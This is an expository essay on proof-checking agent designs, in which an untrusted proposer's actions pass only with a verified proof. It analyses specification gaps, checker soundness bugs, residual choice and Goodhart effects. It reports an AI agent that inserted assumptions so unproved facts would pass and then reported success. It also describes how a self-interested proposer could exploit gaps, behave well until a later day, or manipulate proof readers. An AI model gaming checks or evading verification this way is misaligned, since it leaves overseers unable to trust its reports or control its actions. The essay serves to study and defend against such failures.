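# What an untrusted proposer can still do when every action must pass a proof checker

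## How an agent can act on proofs from a component it does not trust

A proof-checking agent acts on a proposal only when the proposal comes with a formal proof that it meets a condition the designers fixed in advance. The proposer is a large and capable program, perhaps one whose workings nobody understands, that searches for actions and for proofs about them. The checker is a small program that accepts or rejects each proof. The designers trust the checker but not the proposer. If the condition captures what they want, the agent's actions can be acceptable even if the proposer is untrustworthy. It is harder to determine how much influence the proposer still has.

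Computer scientists used this division of labour before anyone applied it to general-purpose agents. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes how an operating system can run programs from unknown sources as long as each program carries a proof that it obeys a published safety policy. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes the general scheme. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) applies a similar test within a self-modifying problem solver, which rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the rewrite has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.

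The most relevant version here is the suggester-verifier architecture, which Fallenstein and Soares described in 2014 in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their suggester is the proposer and their verifier is the checker. They focused mainly on agents that build successors of the same design. Gödel's and Löb's theorems stop such an agent from simply trusting a successor that relies on the same axioms, but the basic design does not depend on that complication.

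### Proofs and checkers

A formal proof is a finite list of formulas in a fixed symbolic language, where each formula is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules. This is stricter than a proof in everyday mathematics, which is an argument that convinces other mathematicians. The axioms and rules make up a formal system, or theory, and the last formula of a formal proof is a theorem of that theory.

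A toy theory about a water tank might have two axioms: "the valve is shut" and "if the valve is shut, the tank does not overflow". Listing both axioms, followed by "the tank does not overflow", gives a proof, because the rule modus ponens permits the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". A program can confirm this without any information about water. It checks that the first two lines are axioms and that the third has the form the rule allows. Real theories are much richer, but checking works the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a formal system must by definition have a mechanical procedure for recognising its axioms and the legitimate uses of its rules, so a machine can always decide whether a given finite list of formulas is a proof.

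Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because the searcher starts with only the statement to be proved. The crudest method is to generate all possible proofs in order of size, which, as Schmidhuber notes, takes time exponential in the size of the proof. If each line could be any of ten formulas, a twenty-line proof would be one of 10²⁰ candidates, but checking it would take only twenty steps. The search may also never end. For a consistent theory that contains ordinary arithmetic, no algorithm decides in general whether a statement is a theorem, so a searcher that has found nothing after a year may be close to a proof or looking for one that does not exist.

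In practice, too, proofs have been easier to check than to generate. Necula and Lee wrote network packet filters, small programs that select which data packets to pass on, and attached safety proofs to them. Validating each program's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and had to be done only once. Generating the proofs was the main practical difficulty.

Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe theorem provers that output a justification simple enough for a small, separate program to check, a property known as the de Bruijn criterion. Such a prover can be enormous and unreliable (Davis and Myreen imagine a multithreaded program running on a cluster with graphics processors), because a bad inference only causes the checker to reject the result. The trusted part can be tiny. In HOL Light, a well-known prover, the core that everything else depends on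 has about 400 lines of code.

A checker and its axioms are sound when every statement the checker accepts as proved is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency, which means only that no contradiction can be proved. If somebody has left the valve open, the tank theory above is still consistent, but its theorem is false. An inconsistent theory is worse, because every statement follows from a contradiction under the usual rules of logic. A proposer that found a contradiction could produce a valid proof in favour of any action.

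### The suggester-verifier design, step by step

Fallenstein and Soares model an agent that makes a single decision. It receives one observation, o, from a finite set of possible observations, and takes one action, a, from a finite set of possible actions. The action covers everything the agent does, including any change to its own code.

A fallback policy fb assigns a default action fb(o), which can be as simple as "do nothing", to every observation o. The agent also has a definition of an expected utility function EU, where EU(o, a) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the results of action a would be on average after observation o. This function combines a world model, a mathematical description of the environment that fixes how likely each outcome is under each action, with a scoring of the outcomes. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) defines the two separately.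 Its world model is a network of causes and effects, its score is a quantity U, and expected utility is the average of U given the observation and given that the agent sets its own action to a.

The fallback policy and the suggester must be programs that run, but EU can be defined in the language of set theory without anyone being able to calculate it. A proof can show that one quantity is at least as large as another without giving the value of either. For example, a locked cash box plus a coin is worth at least as much as the box alone, whatever the box contains.

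When an observation comes in, the agent runs the suggester on it. The suggester returns either an error value or a pair: an action a, and what purports to be a proof of

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fb(o))

in some agreed theory T. Fallenstein and Soares give ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as an example of T. Following Schmidhuber, they call the inequality the target theorem. It is the formal goal of this design, the exact statement that needs a proof before the agent will depart from its default. Here o and a stand for this particular observation and this particular action, so each new situation calls for a new proof. The checker goes through the lines and confirms that they prove the target theorem for this o and this a. If they do, the agent performs a, and otherwise it performs fb(o).

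*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) gives the whole procedure in three lines of pseudocode. The checker receives the observation, the default, the proposed command and the proof, so it can reject a valid proof about a different command.

Suppose the gauge in the water tank example reads nearly full. The fallback, leaving the valves alone, has an expected utility of 0.5. Opening the drain halfway has an expected utility of 0.7, and opening it fully, which floods the yard, has one of 0.3.

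| What the proposer returns | Result of the check | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| "Open halfway" with a valid proof of the target theorem | Accepted | Opens the drain halfway |
| "Open halfway" with a proof that contains a wrong step | Rejected | Leaves the valves alone |
| "Open halfway" with a correct proof of a different statement | Rejected | Leaves the valves alone |
| "Open fully" with any purported proof | Rejected, if T is sound | Leaves the valves alone |
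| An error value | Nothing to check | Leaves the valves alone |

In the second and third rows, the agent passes up a good action because the checker examines only the proof, not whether the action is good. An action exactly as good as the fallback can pass, since the inequality is not strict.

### Why the agent does at least as well as its fallback

Let act(o) be the action the agent takes after observation o, and let fb(o) be the fallback action. Either act(o) is the fallback, in which case the two have equal expected utility, or the checker has accepted a proof in T that EU(o, act(o)) ≥ EU(o, fb(o)). If T is sound, the proved inequality is true, so the agent's action is at least as good as the fallback for every observation.

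The inequality holds whether the suggester is well-meaning, riddled with bugs, or bent on causing harm. Necula points out that proof-carrying code has a similar property. If someone tampers with a program and its proof on the way to the user, validation will usually fail, and in the few cases where it succeeds, the altered program is still safe. The recipient therefore doesn't need to check a signature or know who wrote the code.

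The guarantee covers only expected utility. If the fallback yields a utility of 0.5 for certain, a gamble with equal chances of 1 and 0 has the same expected utility, so it meets the target theorem even though it ends worse than the fallback half the time. The guarantee also depends on how good the fallback is. Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing" because it is at least unlikely to destroy the world. That is plausible for an agent that hasn't started anything, but much less so for one that is halfway through landing an aircraft.

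The designers rely on the suggester to make the agent useful. Fallenstein and Soares explain this with a phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted a general artificial intelligence to be "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The the suggester is responsible for the first part of that goal, and the checker and the fallback policy are responsible for the second. If the suggester returned only errors, the agent would behave exactly like its fallback policy, so it would be just as safe and just as useful as that policy. To do any good, the suggester has to find both a better action and a proof that it is no worse than the default.

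Sometimes the proposer will find a better action but no proof that it is better. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove or refute some statements, and a given inequality about EU may be one of them. The inequality may also have a proof that is too long for anyone to find in time. Schmidhuber accepts the same limit for the Gödel machine, which has to ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove. If the checker is sound, these failures make the agent miss opportunities but never make it do worse, in expectation, than its default.

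### What the argument takes for granted

Fallenstein and Soares condition their conclusion on believing that the theorems of T are true. Most mathematicians would readily believe this of ZFC on paper, but trusting a checker that runs on a computer requires more. Davis and Myreen divide the trustworthiness of a theorem prover into three properties: the logic is sound and consistent, the source code follows the logic faithfully, and the underlying software executes the source code correctly. They used machine-checked proofs to establish all three for a prover called Milawa. Its kernel, the part that determines what counts as proved, has 1,700 lines of Lisp and runs on 8,200 lines of verified machine code plus an unverified 200-line C program. The proofs don't establish that the physical processor behaves according to its specification, which Davis and Myreen call a question for physics.

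Most checkers in use have had less scrutiny than that. Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians, has its own kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which require protection only against mistakes, from possibly malicious ones that try to mislead. It recommends a tool called Comparator for the riskiest cases, which include "unaligned AI". According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a pass from Comparator means that the submitted proof establishes the same statement as a trusted file, uses only permitted axioms, and is accepted by the kernel. The kernel's acceptance is only as reliable as the kernel itself. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a flaw that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) records. The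 soundness of a working checker is a well-supported engineering assumption, but a strong searcher is the kind of system that might find a case where it fails.

The argument also treats the suggester as a mathematical function, which turns an observation into an output and does nothing else. A real program might run forever, or write to the memory where the checker keeps its results. Setting a time limit and using the fallback when it expires would deal with the first problem. To address the second, Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, and checks it outside.

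The formula EU must also express the intended goal, which the checker cannot verify because it treats EU as a string of symbols. Suppose the world model for the water tank omits a cellar below the drain. The proof that opening the drain halfway beats doing nothing can then be valid, and the theory T sound, but the cellar will still flood because the formal goal differs from the intended one. A Gödel machine includes the description of the environment among its axioms, so a mistake in it would make the theory unsound. Fallenstein and Soares instead put the description in the definition of EU. A definition cannot be false, so the same mistake leaves T sound and yields a true theorem about the wrong function.

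How hard it is to write down a suitable EU depends on the world. Kumar and Fallenstein tried to implement the design for an agent in Botworld, an artificial grid world of robots. People wrote Botworld's rules, so they are known exactly. Even there, the suggester's proofs must include an internal copy of Botworld and a definition of the utility function, and finishing a self-improving agent was estimated to take four person-years, on top of more than 25 already spent on the underlying tools. Kumar and Fallenstein called proofs for AI in general "premature" because the specifications were still unclear. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about a physical environment, but they defend it as a starting point, partly because it is a natural tool for reasoning about source code.

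## What a valid proof leaves undecided

An accepted proof shows that the proposed action meets the formal goal. The designers still do not know whether it meets their intended goal, or why the proposer chose it over the other actions that would have passed.

### Accepted set, specification gap and residual choice

Suppose the water tank's controller now plans a day at a time. It divides the day into 20 periods of 72 minutes and keeps the drain valve either open or shut for each one, giving 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible schedules. The fallback is to keep the valve shut all day. The target theorem is again the formal goal, and it has a proof in the agreed theory T for 4,096 of the schedules.

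Those 4,096 schedules form the accepted set, which contains every action for which a valid proof of the formal goal exists. For an observation o,

accepted set = { a : T proves EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fb(o)) }

The accepted set depends on the theory, the formal goal and the observation, but not on the proposer. A weak proposer might find proofs for only a dozen of the 4,096 schedules. A stronger one can find proofs for more, so it has more schedules to choose from.

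Suppose that eight of the 4,096 schedules damage a pipe that the world model omits. Their proofs are still valid, but the designers would rather use the fallback than damage the pipe. These schedules belong to the specification gap, the set of actions that satisfy the formal goal but not the intended one. An action in the gap can also lack a proof, in which case the agent will never perform it.

Researchers in software verification use similar terms. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) refers to an "intent-specification gap", and *Intent Formalization* (2026) defines an "intent gap" as the distance between what a user means and what a program does. Treating the gap as a set of actions makes it possible to count those actions.

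Residual choice is the proposer's freedom to choose among the actions or proofs that would pass. In the example, the proposer decides which of the 4,096 schedules the agent follows. It would still have this freedom if the specification gap were empty. The proposer can also choose the fallback by withholding a proof. With the target theorem, this gives it no extra option, because the fallback is as good as itself and so is already in the accepted set. If the formal goal were a different condition, such as "the tank is never more than 90% full", the fallback might fail it, and withholding a proof would then give the proposer an extra option.

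Optimisation pressure is how strongly a search selects for some feature of its result. *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes measuring it as the base-two logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that a random draw would do at least as well by the searcher's preferences. A uniform draw from the accepted set lands on one of the eight harmful schedules one time in 512, or 2⁹, so a proposer that always picks one of them exerts nine bits of pressure towards damaging the pipe. The figure depends on the distribution chosen for comparison, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* interprets as what would happen without any action or under some default action. It does not depend on how much effort the search took. In a comment below *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader suggests keeping the word "pressure" for that effort, but the effort makes no difference to the damage to the pipe.

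### How a gap differs from a fault in the checker

A bad action can pass the checker because of a specification gap or a bug. If the formal goal, exactly as written, is true of the action, the gap is in the goal. If it is false, the checker or its axioms are unsound.

The flaw that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026 was a bug in this sense. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. Lean accepted the invalid proof because it exploited a mistake in the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plainly false statement, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report. In September, the release notes of Lean (2026) listed three more soundness faults found through adversarial testing with AI.

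A second, independently written checker can help against such bugs. According to Lean's July release notes, an external checker called nanoda did not have the same flaw, although Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both Lean's flaw and an unrelated one in nanoda. A second checker would not help with the water tank, because every correct checker accepts the eight harmful schedules.

A proposer may also try to change what it has to prove. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote security software and proved properties of it with the tool GNATprove. Early on, an agent could not prove some of the required facts, so it inserted instructions that made the tool assume them, then reported success. This amounts to adding unjustified axioms, a soundness problem rather than a specification gap. The suggester-verifier design prevents it by fixing the theory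 and the target theorem in advance.

Whether bugs in the checker or gaps in the formal goal deserve more worry depends partly on who writes the proofs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, a page about an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, advises readers worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead, because those are much more likely to cause trouble. That is good advice for proofs written in good faith, but the faults in Lean suggest that it is less reliable when a strong searcher is looking for errors in the checker. Bugs are easier to judge than gaps because the rules of the logic determine what the checker should have done, whereas no such standard exists for the formal goal.

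### Three sources of a gap

#### The formula does not express what the designers want

*claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a specification for a list-sorting program that requires the output to be in increasing order but does not require it to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. Checking the proof does not reveal such mistakes. In the part of *claimcheck*'s test set written in the verification language Dafny, every example that the researchers had labelled defective still passed verification.

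A formula can also be vacuously true, meaning that its assumptions are never met. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* takes the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd and shows a faulty formal version that also assumes the prime equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the theorem is true and the kernel accepts it. If the tank's formal goal began "if the gauge reads below zero" and the gauge never did, all 1,048,576 schedules would pass.

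Sometimes a request has two meanings. *Intent Formalization* discusses a request to remove duplicates from a list, which could mean keeping one copy of each number or deleting every number that occurs more than once. A formal condition expresses only one of these readings, and the proof applies only to that one.

In Philipp's project, GNATprove confirmed 49,280 proof obligations across the collection of programs, but an error remained in one of them, an implementation of the SSH protocol for secure connections. The agent had swapped two of the values that go into each encryption key. The opening handshake appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet failed when the program communicated with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. The proofs for this module covered only the absence of run-time errors, such as reading outside an array, and nobody had specified the order of the values as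 a property to prove.

#### The world model is wrong or incomplete

Better scoring of outcomes would not stop the eight harmful schedules. Even if the designers gave damaged pipes the worst possible score, those schedules would still pass, because the model predicts no damage to any pipe.

The seL4 page describes a real case of this kind. One of the kernel's proofs shows that secrets do not leak between programs, assuming that the model includes every channel through which information could travel. The developers know that the model covers the kernel's storage channels but not timing channels, through which one program can infer another's secret from how long operations take. The proof is still valid, but its conclusion holds only for the channels in the model.

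A wrong formula and a wrong model can affect the same piece of software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. Its main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original, which would also be true of a "compressor" that left every file unchanged. Another AI agent ran the library more than 105 million times on deliberately awkward inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere. One came from a missing specification. The part that reads archive files had no theorems, and a 156-byte file falsely labelled as holding several exabytes of data could crash it. The other came from a false assumption that Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code every Lean proof relies on, was correct. A similar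 file could overflow a memory buffer in the runtime.

When a system built from two proven parts fails, it is not always easy to say which part is at fault. *Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) discusses an attack on WPA2, a Wi-Fi security protocol. Both the handshake that agrees on a key and the encryption that uses it had security proofs. An attacker could still block the last message of the handshake, so that the access point resent the previous message and the victim's device installed the same key again. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat under one key, and the attacker could then decrypt traffic. The flaw lasted more than a decade because the proofs did not cover how the two parts interacted.

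A wider model would not have been enough to catch the attack without an additional property to check. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* reports that formal models vulnerable to the attack violated none of the security properties that the Wi-Fi standard requires.

#### Somebody reads or runs the proposal

EU(o, a) depends on the observation and the action, but not on the proof. Two proofs of the same target theorem are therefore equivalent under the formal goal, even if reading one would affect an engineer very differently from reading the other.

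*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* imagines a hostile genie in a bottle whose messages must pass through an automatic filter. A valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis could also contain a threat that tricks its readers into giving the genie more influence. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies could also be a destructive AI. The genie could also send information through the timing of its message, so the post recommends that the filter always report after the same delay. A commenter describes the general problem as correct information whose "degrees of freedom besides correctness" the genie has optimised against the reader.

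This could count as another omission from the world model, since the model leaves out the people who read proofs. Unlike with the missing pipe, however, the proposal can do harm even if the checker rejects it. If an engineer opens each failed proof to find out what went wrong, the proposer can send the engineer any text it likes without proving anything. If the tank's controller deletes each proof after checking it, the proposer can't do this, although anyone watching the valve can still see the schedule.

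### The argument that nothing can be lost

In the suggester-verifier design, every accepted action is provably no worse than the fallback. The argument that the designers therefore lose nothing by letting the proposer try has five premises, and each can fail in a different way.

| Premise | What makes it fail |
|---|---|
| The agent departs from the fallback only after the checker accepts a proof of the target theorem | The proposer tampers with the agent or the checker |
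| Whatever the checker accepts is true | A bug in the checker, or false axioms |
| If the target theorem is true of an action, the action is no worse than the fallback by the intended goal | A specification gap, from a wrong formula or a wrong world model |
| The proposer affects the world only through the action the agent performs | Somebody reads or runs the proposal |
| If the outcome is no worse than the fallback's, nothing is lost | Residual choice, whenever better actions were available |

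If the first four premises hold, the result is at least as good as the fallback in expectation. This minimum can be well below the best available result. Suppose the formula and the model are both right, the fallback has an expected utility of 0.5, and the best schedule in the accepted set has 0.9. The proposer can offer a schedule with an expected utility of exactly 0.5, perhaps because it suits the proposer, and the agent will follow it. The proposer can also return an error, and the agent will use the fallback. The designers cannot easily tell whether an error means that the proposer found no proof or that it withheld one.

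Compared with an agent that always uses its fallback, the designers have lost nothing in this case and have only missed a gain. But people rarely install a powerful proposer to get the fallback. If the designers had previously employed an engineer who achieved 0.8 by setting the valve by hand, and they dismissed the engineer when the new system arrived, they are now 0.3 worse off. The guarantee still holds because it doesn't cover performance relative to the engineer.

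The designers could require a higher expected utility before a schedule passes, but if the formula or the model is wrong, the stricter requirement can increase the share of bad actions among those that pass. This is one form of Goodhart's law.

### Gap or no gap, neutral or self-interested

A specification gap makes harm possible, and how the proposer chooses among accepted actions determines how often it happens. A neutral selector picks without favouring any accepted action, as a uniform draw does, while a self-interested selector ranks them by its own preference. In the water-tank example, the designers remove the gap by adding the pipe to the world model, so the eight harmful schedules no longer have valid proofs. Suppose the remaining 4,088 schedules have an average expected utility of 0.6.

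| | Neutral selector | Self-interested selector |
|---|---|---|
| No gap (4,088 schedules pass) | No damage to the pipe; expected utility averages 0.6 | No damage to the pipe; expected utility can be as low as the fallback's 0.5 |
| Gap (4,096 schedules pass, 8 of them harmful) | Damage with a probability of 0.2% each day | Damage every time, if the proposer wants it |

The proofs are equally valid in all four cases. When the gap is present, replacing a neutral selector with one that selects for the damage makes harm 512 times as likely, even though the checker, the formal goal and the accepted set stay the same.

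*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes the same contrast with human inspectors in place of a proof checker. It imagines an evil superintelligence that must be honest except in choosing which future worlds to show people for approval. The superintelligence would design a world that passes inspection but hides enormous suffering. The post argues that a random choice among the worlds people find acceptable would probably turn out well, because worlds built to deceive must meet very specific criteria and are therefore rare.

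The tank example assumes that harmful schedules are rare. With a worse formal goal, 4,000 of the 4,096 schedules that pass the checker could be harmful, and a neutral selector would then do harm on 98% of days. Even a small gap in the formal goal becomes serious if the agent acts often enough. If the daily probability of damaging the pipe is one in 512 and the draws are independent, the chance of damaging it at least once in a year is about 51%.

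A proposer with no interest in the outcome can still favor a harmful schedule. If it returns the first proof it finds, and one of the eight harmful schedules happens to have the shortest proof, it may choose that schedule every day. A self-interested proposer, in turn, need not be hostile. If it prefers to move the valve as often as possible, and frequent movement is what damages the pipe, it will cause the damage without aiming to. If it prefers to move the valve as little as possible, it may avoid the eight schedules altogether and do less harm than a random draw.

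A clean record does little to distinguish these cases. A neutral selector has about an 82% chance of not damaging the pipe in 100 days, and a proposer trying to damage it can choose harmless schedules for 100 days and a harmful one on day 101.

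## Goodhart's law when the formal goal is a pass mark

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. People discussing the law usually imagine an optimiser that maximises a score, but a proof-checking agent needs only a proof that the score reaches a pass mark. In the suggester-verifier design, the score is EU(o, a) and the pass mark is the expected utility of the fallback, but designers could choose any number c and require a proof of EU(o, a) ≥ c.

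The standard classification of Goodhart effects suggests that they can occur even under a pass mark, which gives no extra credit for scoring above it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) consider a regulator who cares about a goal G but can act only on a metric M. The regulator picks a threshold c and permits every state s with M(s) ≥ c, so c is a pass mark. This selection alone is enough to produce regressional and extremal Goodhart effects. Causal and adversarial effects also require somebody to intervene in the system.

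### The four Goodhart effects at a threshold

In the water-tank example, M is the expected utility that the formal goal assigns to a valve schedule, and G is the schedule's value under the intended goal.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest effect. If M equals G plus random noise, schedules that the model overrates are more likely to pass than schedules it underrates. A schedule that passes therefore tends to be worse than its score, though it still tends to be better than one picked without any test. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. A formal proof that M reaches the mark does not reduce the error, which is fixed for each schedule and acts like noise only because nobody knows its size.

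Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads to states where the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed and height, whose relationship changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. Suppose the tank's designers fitted their model to days with two or three valve movements. The model does not predict that on a day with 19 movements, the motor overheats and the valve sticks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, but optimising too hard leads away from the typical. A low pass mark admits plenty of typical schedules, so a random draw from those that pass will usually be fine. But the mark restricts only the score, so a schedule can score barely more than the fallback and still move the valve 19 times.

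Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the metric without changing the goal in the usual way. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the metric without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a less obvious example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a learned scoring model rewards length, and selection then produces long answers that are no better. If the tank's formal goal were "the gauge reads below 90%", jamming the gauge at 60% would satisfy it. A threshold doesn't prevent this, because one intervention can set the reading to any value. A causal world model like Soares's helps somewhat, because a correct one would show that jamming the gauge leaves the water level unchanged, but the designers would still have to score the water level instead of the reading.

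In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals breaks the relationship between the metric and the goal, possibly through the other three effects. Manheim and Garrabrant model a case in which the regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus an error X, and the agent, whose own goal is G_A, first selects states where G_A × X is high. Suppose G_A and X are each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The agent keeps the states where the two have the same sign, which gains it nothing on average, since half of them have G_A = −1. The regulator's threshold then selects for X = +1, and so also for G_A = +1, which completes the agent's selection. A proposer that faces a proof checker can be more direct, because it knows the formal goal before it chooses what to propose.

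*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded the adversarial Goodhart effect from its conclusions, on the grounds that the models of 2022 were too weak to carry out adversarial strategies. It warned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

### Why the tails of the error matter

How good is an action that passes, on average? *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) answers this for a simple model, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the theorems and proofs. The score of an action is U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is an error. Someone draws actions at random and keeps those with U ≥ t. The average true value of the actions that pass is

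E[V | V + X ≥ t]

The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, that is, on how quickly extreme values become rare.

In the heavy-tailed case, V and X are independent, V has a finite mean, and X is subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent draws of X is enormous, one draw almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. V must also have a sufficiently lighter tail than X, meaning that for some p > 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. Under these conditions, E[V | V + X ≥ t] approaches E[V] as t grows, so an extremely demanding pass mark is no better than having none. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

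In the light-tailed case, V and X are again independent, and V has a finite mean but no upper limit. P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, so each additional unit of error becomes less likely. The average value of a passing action therefore grows without limit as the pass mark rises.

This is because a high total can come from high value, large error, or some of each. If the error X is normal, only 0.9% of errors above 4 are also above 5. Large errors are so rare that a high total most likely comes from a moderate amount of both. If X instead follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve whose tails shrink only as 1/x³, about 55% of errors above 4 are also above 5. Larger errors are then not much rarer than large ones, so nearly all of the increase in the total from further selection is error.

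When V has a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this can be made exact. Integration by parts gives

E[V | U ≥ t] = f(t) / P(U ≥ t)

where f is the probability density of U. The right-hand side is the rate at which passing actions drop out as the mark goes up. If a slightly higher mark would eliminate most of them, their average value is high. If it would eliminate hardly any, the average is close to zero, the value of a random draw.

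If V and X are independent standard normals and t = 4, their sum has a standard deviation of √2. The pass mark is then 2.83 standard deviations above the mean, and about one draw in 430 passes. The average total among those that pass is 4.42. Since V and X have the same distribution, each contributes half of this on average, so the average of V is 2.21. The table compares this with the result for a heavy-tailed error.

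| Pass mark t | Average V with normal error | Average V with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a modest pass mark raises the average V, but the gain disappears when the mark is strict. Neither theorem covers an error with an exponential tail. If X is exponential with a mean of 1, the average V approaches 1 as the pass mark rises.

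*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the same kind of model. Goodhart's law is very weak when the error is normally distributed, but if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sorts such results into three regimes: benign, where optimisation remains useful; weak, where it becomes useless; and strong, where further optimisation lowers the expected value of the goal.

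Even in the strong regime, an independent error never makes the average passing action worse than a random one, because the probability that an action passes, P(X ≥ t − v), never falls as its true value v rises. In the table, the heavy-tailed column falls towards zero but never below it.

### When the error depends on the action

Independence between error and value is a strong assumption, and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges that real cases violate it. For example, more complicated plans probably have larger effects and larger errors in their evaluation. A reviewer objects below the post that people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. Smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than humans. Independent noise does not describe that kind of failure. Replying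 to comments, one of the post's authors explains that earlier work had already formalised the extremal effect, and that they wanted to show that things can go wrong even when error and value are independent.

The review's objection applies especially to a formal goal. When a world model omits something, its errors fall on the actions that affect the omitted thing. If the tank's schedules score well by releasing water in sudden bursts, and the bursts damage a pipe outside the model, the highest-scoring schedules have the least accurate scores.

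The problem can remain even when errors are unbiased and have light tails. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which V is a standard normal, and the error X is normal with mean zero and a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, but exactly zero otherwise. The error therefore averages zero for every value of V. As the mark rises, nearly all passing actions come from the middle band, because only there are errors large enough to help. Kwa and colleagues say the average V of passing actions approaches 0. It actually approaches 1, because actions near the top of the band need slightly less error to pass. Their conclusion still holds, because the average levels off, whereas it would grow without limit if the error were the same size but independent of V. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that with other kinds of dependence, an optimised plan can be worse than a random one.

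Some evidence about which assumption fails in practice comes from learned scoring models rather than formal goals. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in the scores that two such models gave to tens of thousands of text sequences. By their theorem, further optimisation should not be harmful if errors are light-tailed and independent of value. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found that true quality declined when optimisation of small models went too far. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and value explains the discrepancy.

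### What the proposer's choice adds to the threshold

E[V | V + X ≥ t] is the expected value of V for an action drawn at random from those that pass. Kwa and colleagues note that this could represent an agent that takes random acceptable actions. A self-interested proposer does not choose at random, so the average describes only the effect of the threshold.

In the example with two standard normals and a mark of 4, suppose the proposer finds 1,000 passing actions and submits the one with the lowest true value V. For a given total U, V is normally distributed around U/2 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The lowest of 1,000 normal draws is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean. With the variation in U included, the expected V of the submitted action is about −0.14. The threshold raised the average V from 0 to 2.21, but about ten bits of selection by the proposer more than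 cancelled that gain. Only about one passing action in 850 has a negative V, so a random audit of passing actions would probably miss them.

If the proposer can search a million passing actions, the worst has an expected V of about −1.3. More proofs don't change this, because all of those actions meet the mark. A proposer that shared the designers' goal and could recognise value would instead pick the best of its 1,000 actions, with a V of about 4.6.

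This also limits what the tail theorems can guarantee. With a light-tailed independent error, the average V of passing actions rises without limit as the mark rises, but an action can pass any fixed mark with an arbitrarily low V. For example, an action with a V of −10 and an X of 14 passes a mark of 4. A neutral search would never find this action, but a proposer that can construct actions with chosen properties might be able to produce it deliberately.

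### Whether a specification that can be fully satisfied relieves the pressure

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2024) propose that AI systems should carry quantitative safety guarantees, which a verifier derives from a world model and a safety specification. They exclude specifications with unbounded scores. They explain in a footnote that complete satisfaction must be possible "in order to relieve optimisation pressure", so the degree of satisfaction must be bounded, at least in theory.

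The footnote's claim holds for a search whose only aim is to satisfy the specification, because such a search gains nothing by continuing once a proposal passes. With the heavy-tailed error in the table above, stopping at a score of 2 gives an average value of 0.91, while continuing to ever higher scores gives almost no value.

A bounded score is not sufficient even for that kind of search. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an AI that gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A 0.9999 probability of a pink car still has a higher expected utility than a 0.999 probability, so the AI could use any amount of resources to make sure. It has no reason to continue only if the designers also set a pass mark for the probability, such as 0.95. Requiring a proof that EU(o, a) ≥ c sets that kind of mark, provided c is achievable.

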